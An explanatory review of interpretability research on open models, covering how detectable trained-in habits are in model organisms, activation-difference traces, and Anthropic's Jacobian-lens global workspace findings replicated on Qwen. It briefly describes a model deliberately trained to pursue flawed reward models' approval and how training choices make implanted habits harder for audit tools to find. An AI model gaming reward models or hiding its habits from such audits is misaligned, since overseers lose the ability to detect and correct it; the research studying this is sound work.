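Habits worked into OLMo's DPO data were among the hardest to find with either the oracle or steering, for every habit and both base models. The same was true with the logit lens, except for the Italian food habit. No ranking of the other training methods held across habits, tools and base models. Changing only how the team produced the submarine examples also made that habit harder to detect. Retraining with the data in a different order made little difference, at least for the cake facts, so luck in training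 probably doesn't explain the results.

The distillation results are relevant to today's open models. A model trained on text from Claude could pick up one of Claude's habits even if it started from another company's base model, which is roughly how Szablewski's students learned theirs. The model might then show the habit as often as Claude does, with the habit much harder to read from its activations. On-policy merges like those behind Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 may give different results, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with them.

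A lower detection rate doesn't prove that the model produces the habit through a different mechanism, because the tool may have been detecting something else that came with the training. Szablewski and colleagues think that directly trained models are easy to interpret partly because their training text is unnatural in style, and that a distilled student isn't trained on that text. If so, a tool could succeed on a model organism by detecting the style, then fail on a frontier assistant with the same habit.

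*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, by Minder and colleagues, had already shown how strong such traces can be. The team ran 33 model organisms, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference between each one's activations and its original model's over the first few words. When they added that average back into a model trained to express a love of cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about cat coffee.

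An AI agent that had access to these differences identified the broad purpose of the training in 91 per cent of the models. The best agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39 per cent, even with ten times as many questions. The kind of broad training that turns a base model into an assistant left little or no readable trace.

The two teams disagree about how well mixing in unrelated text removes the traces. Minder and colleagues found that it reduced them sharply, even at one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones. Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts, and in eight comparisons using the activation oracle, mixing lowered detection in two, raised it in two and barely changed it in four. The results may differ partly because Szablewski and colleagues held the strength of the habit constant. In one of Minder's models, the traces nearly vanished after mixing, but the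 model also lost some of its belief in the false facts, which would make any trace fainter.

Szablewski's experiments show that models can exhibit a habit equally often but differ in how easily interpretability tools can find it. The experiments involved no RL, so they don't show how easily the tools would find a habit that emerged during a long RL run.

### A finding from Claude, tested on Qwen

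Anthropic can look inside Claude, and outsiders can check whether what it reports also appears in an open model. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 keeps a small set of concepts available for reasoning, separate from a much larger amount of automatic processing. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness, but the claim matters for interpretability because it concerns where a model stores the intermediate steps of its reasoning.

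They found these concepts with a tool called the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change to a layer's activations would affect the model's final activations, at the current word and later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts:

J = average of (change in final activation ÷ small change in this layer's activation)

Multiplying an activation by the matrix J and applying the model's normal output step gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to use. The averaging separates what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say from its effect in one particular sentence. *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) gives a simple example from an open Qwen model. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spiders", although the word wasn't in the question and the model didn't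 write out any reasoning.

Gurnee and colleagues also changed the concepts the lens found, swapping Spanish for French while Claude read a Spanish passage. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude then said the language was French and gave "Bonjour" as its word for hello. But it kept writing in Spanish, as though the swap had affected only its deliberate answers, not its routine prediction. The concepts the lens found accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation in activations at any layer.

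Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reviewed Anthropic's global workspace paper at the company's request. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he reports that he and two junior researchers replicated a number of its experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, and saw broadly similar phenomena. He also gives a reason to expect this in any capable model. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model has to work out France before it can reach Paris. Many parts of the model may need that result, so it is efficient to store "France" in a consistent form. Because this argument is about what the task requires, it doesn't depend on how the model was post-trained.

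One result didn't fully carry over from Claude to Qwen. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate step (France) changed the answer much more effectively than swapping the answer itself (Paris), as one would expect if Claude worked out the country first. In some of the Qwen prompts that Nanda examined, the two swaps worked about equally well, which would also happen if the model were combining a general sense of "Frenchness" with the request for a capital. Nanda still thinks the step-by-step account is more likely, and he expected some differences because Qwen is a weaker model. But a researcher who had studied only those Qwen prompts would have had less reason to believe that account.

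In another new finding from the replication, the lens showed Chinese phrases meaning "what does this mean" on sentences whose genre or context was unclear, such as an isolated line of verse. Suppressing these phrases made Qwen worse at identifying the kind of text, though Nanda calls the results preliminary. He suspects that English-language models do something similar. However, the lens can only show concepts that have a single token in a model's vocabulary, and Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases. If the lens didn't show such a feature in Claude, the reason might therefore be Claude's vocabulary and not its internals.

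Another part of Anthropic's result depends directly on post-training. Gurnee and colleagues compared Claude with its own base model and found that post-training gave the stored concepts the assistant's point of view. Reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appeared while the post-trained model was still processing the user's message, and other concepts suggested that it was monitoring its own conduct. This point of view could vary much more between developers than the basic workspace does, since it reflects what each company trains its assistant to be.

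Open models offer a way to test how the assistant's point of view varies. DeepSeek-V3, R1-Zero and R1 share a base model and have public weights, but R1-Zero had no SFT or harmlessness training. If the point of view appeared in V3 and R1 but not in R1-Zero, it would probably come from something other than reasoning RL.

The test looks practical. Anthropic used a thousand prompts to build its lens but found that ten work almost as well. Nanda's team fitted a rough version for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model with four prompts, in about an hour on eight H200 chips. R1 is larger and might need more hardware, because fitting the lens takes more memory than running the model. Ready-made lenses also exist for many smaller models, and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a Hugging Face collection, points to a companion set for DeepSeek.

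Nanda was impressed that the lens had exposed the aims of a model deliberately trained to please flawed reward models. But he doubted that this would generalise far, because narrow training can make a model think about its training topic all the time. Szablewski's experiments support that caution. The team used the Jacobian lens among other tools, and its success varied widely with how they had instilled each habit.

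### Open models from closed developers

OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and Meta's Muse Glimmer come from companies whose leading assistants are closed, so studying these models is the closest outsiders can get to studying the internals of those assistants. For gpt-oss, the connection is fairly specific. When OpenAI released it in August 2025, it said it had post-trained the model much like o4-mini, a closed reasoning model, using SFT followed by a large amount of RL. It also said it had not directly trained the chain of thought to look a particular way. The tokenizer is an extended version of the one used for o4-mini and GPT-4o, which would help with tools like the Jacobian lens that can only show concepts that fit into one token.

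Google distilled Gemma 3 from a larger model, then trained it using RL with human preferences, checkable maths answers and code execution. Google has described Gemma as built from the same research and technology as Gemini, but this doesn't mean that Gemma received Gemini's training data or nearly as much RL. A feature found in Gemma could also come from distillation, which Gemini may not have gone through in the same way.

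It is more certain that gpt-oss shares OpenAI's training methods than that it works like OpenAI's assistants inside. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much RL o4-mini had relative to gpt-oss, and both are now well behind GPT-6 Astra. As far as outsiders can tell, gpt-oss also lacks the character training that OpenAI gives to ChatGPT's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both from OpenAI, responded very differently to the same changes in their instructions.

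Much of the best public work on the internals of a frontier assistant concerns Claude, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have released an open-weight model. Researchers who want to follow up that work therefore have to use another company's model, and gpt-oss has no obvious advantage over Qwen for this purpose.

Researchers can already study gpt-oss and Gemma with the Jacobian lens, the tool Anthropic used on Claude. Lin and Chanin offer it for twelve models, including these two, on Neuronpedia, a public site for interpretability tools. The comparison still needs matching results from closed models. Nanda thinks the method is worth trying on Gemini, and Google could run identical tests on Gemma and Gemini and publish how closely the results agree. OpenAI could do the same with gpt-oss and o4-mini. Neither company would have to release any weights or describe its training.
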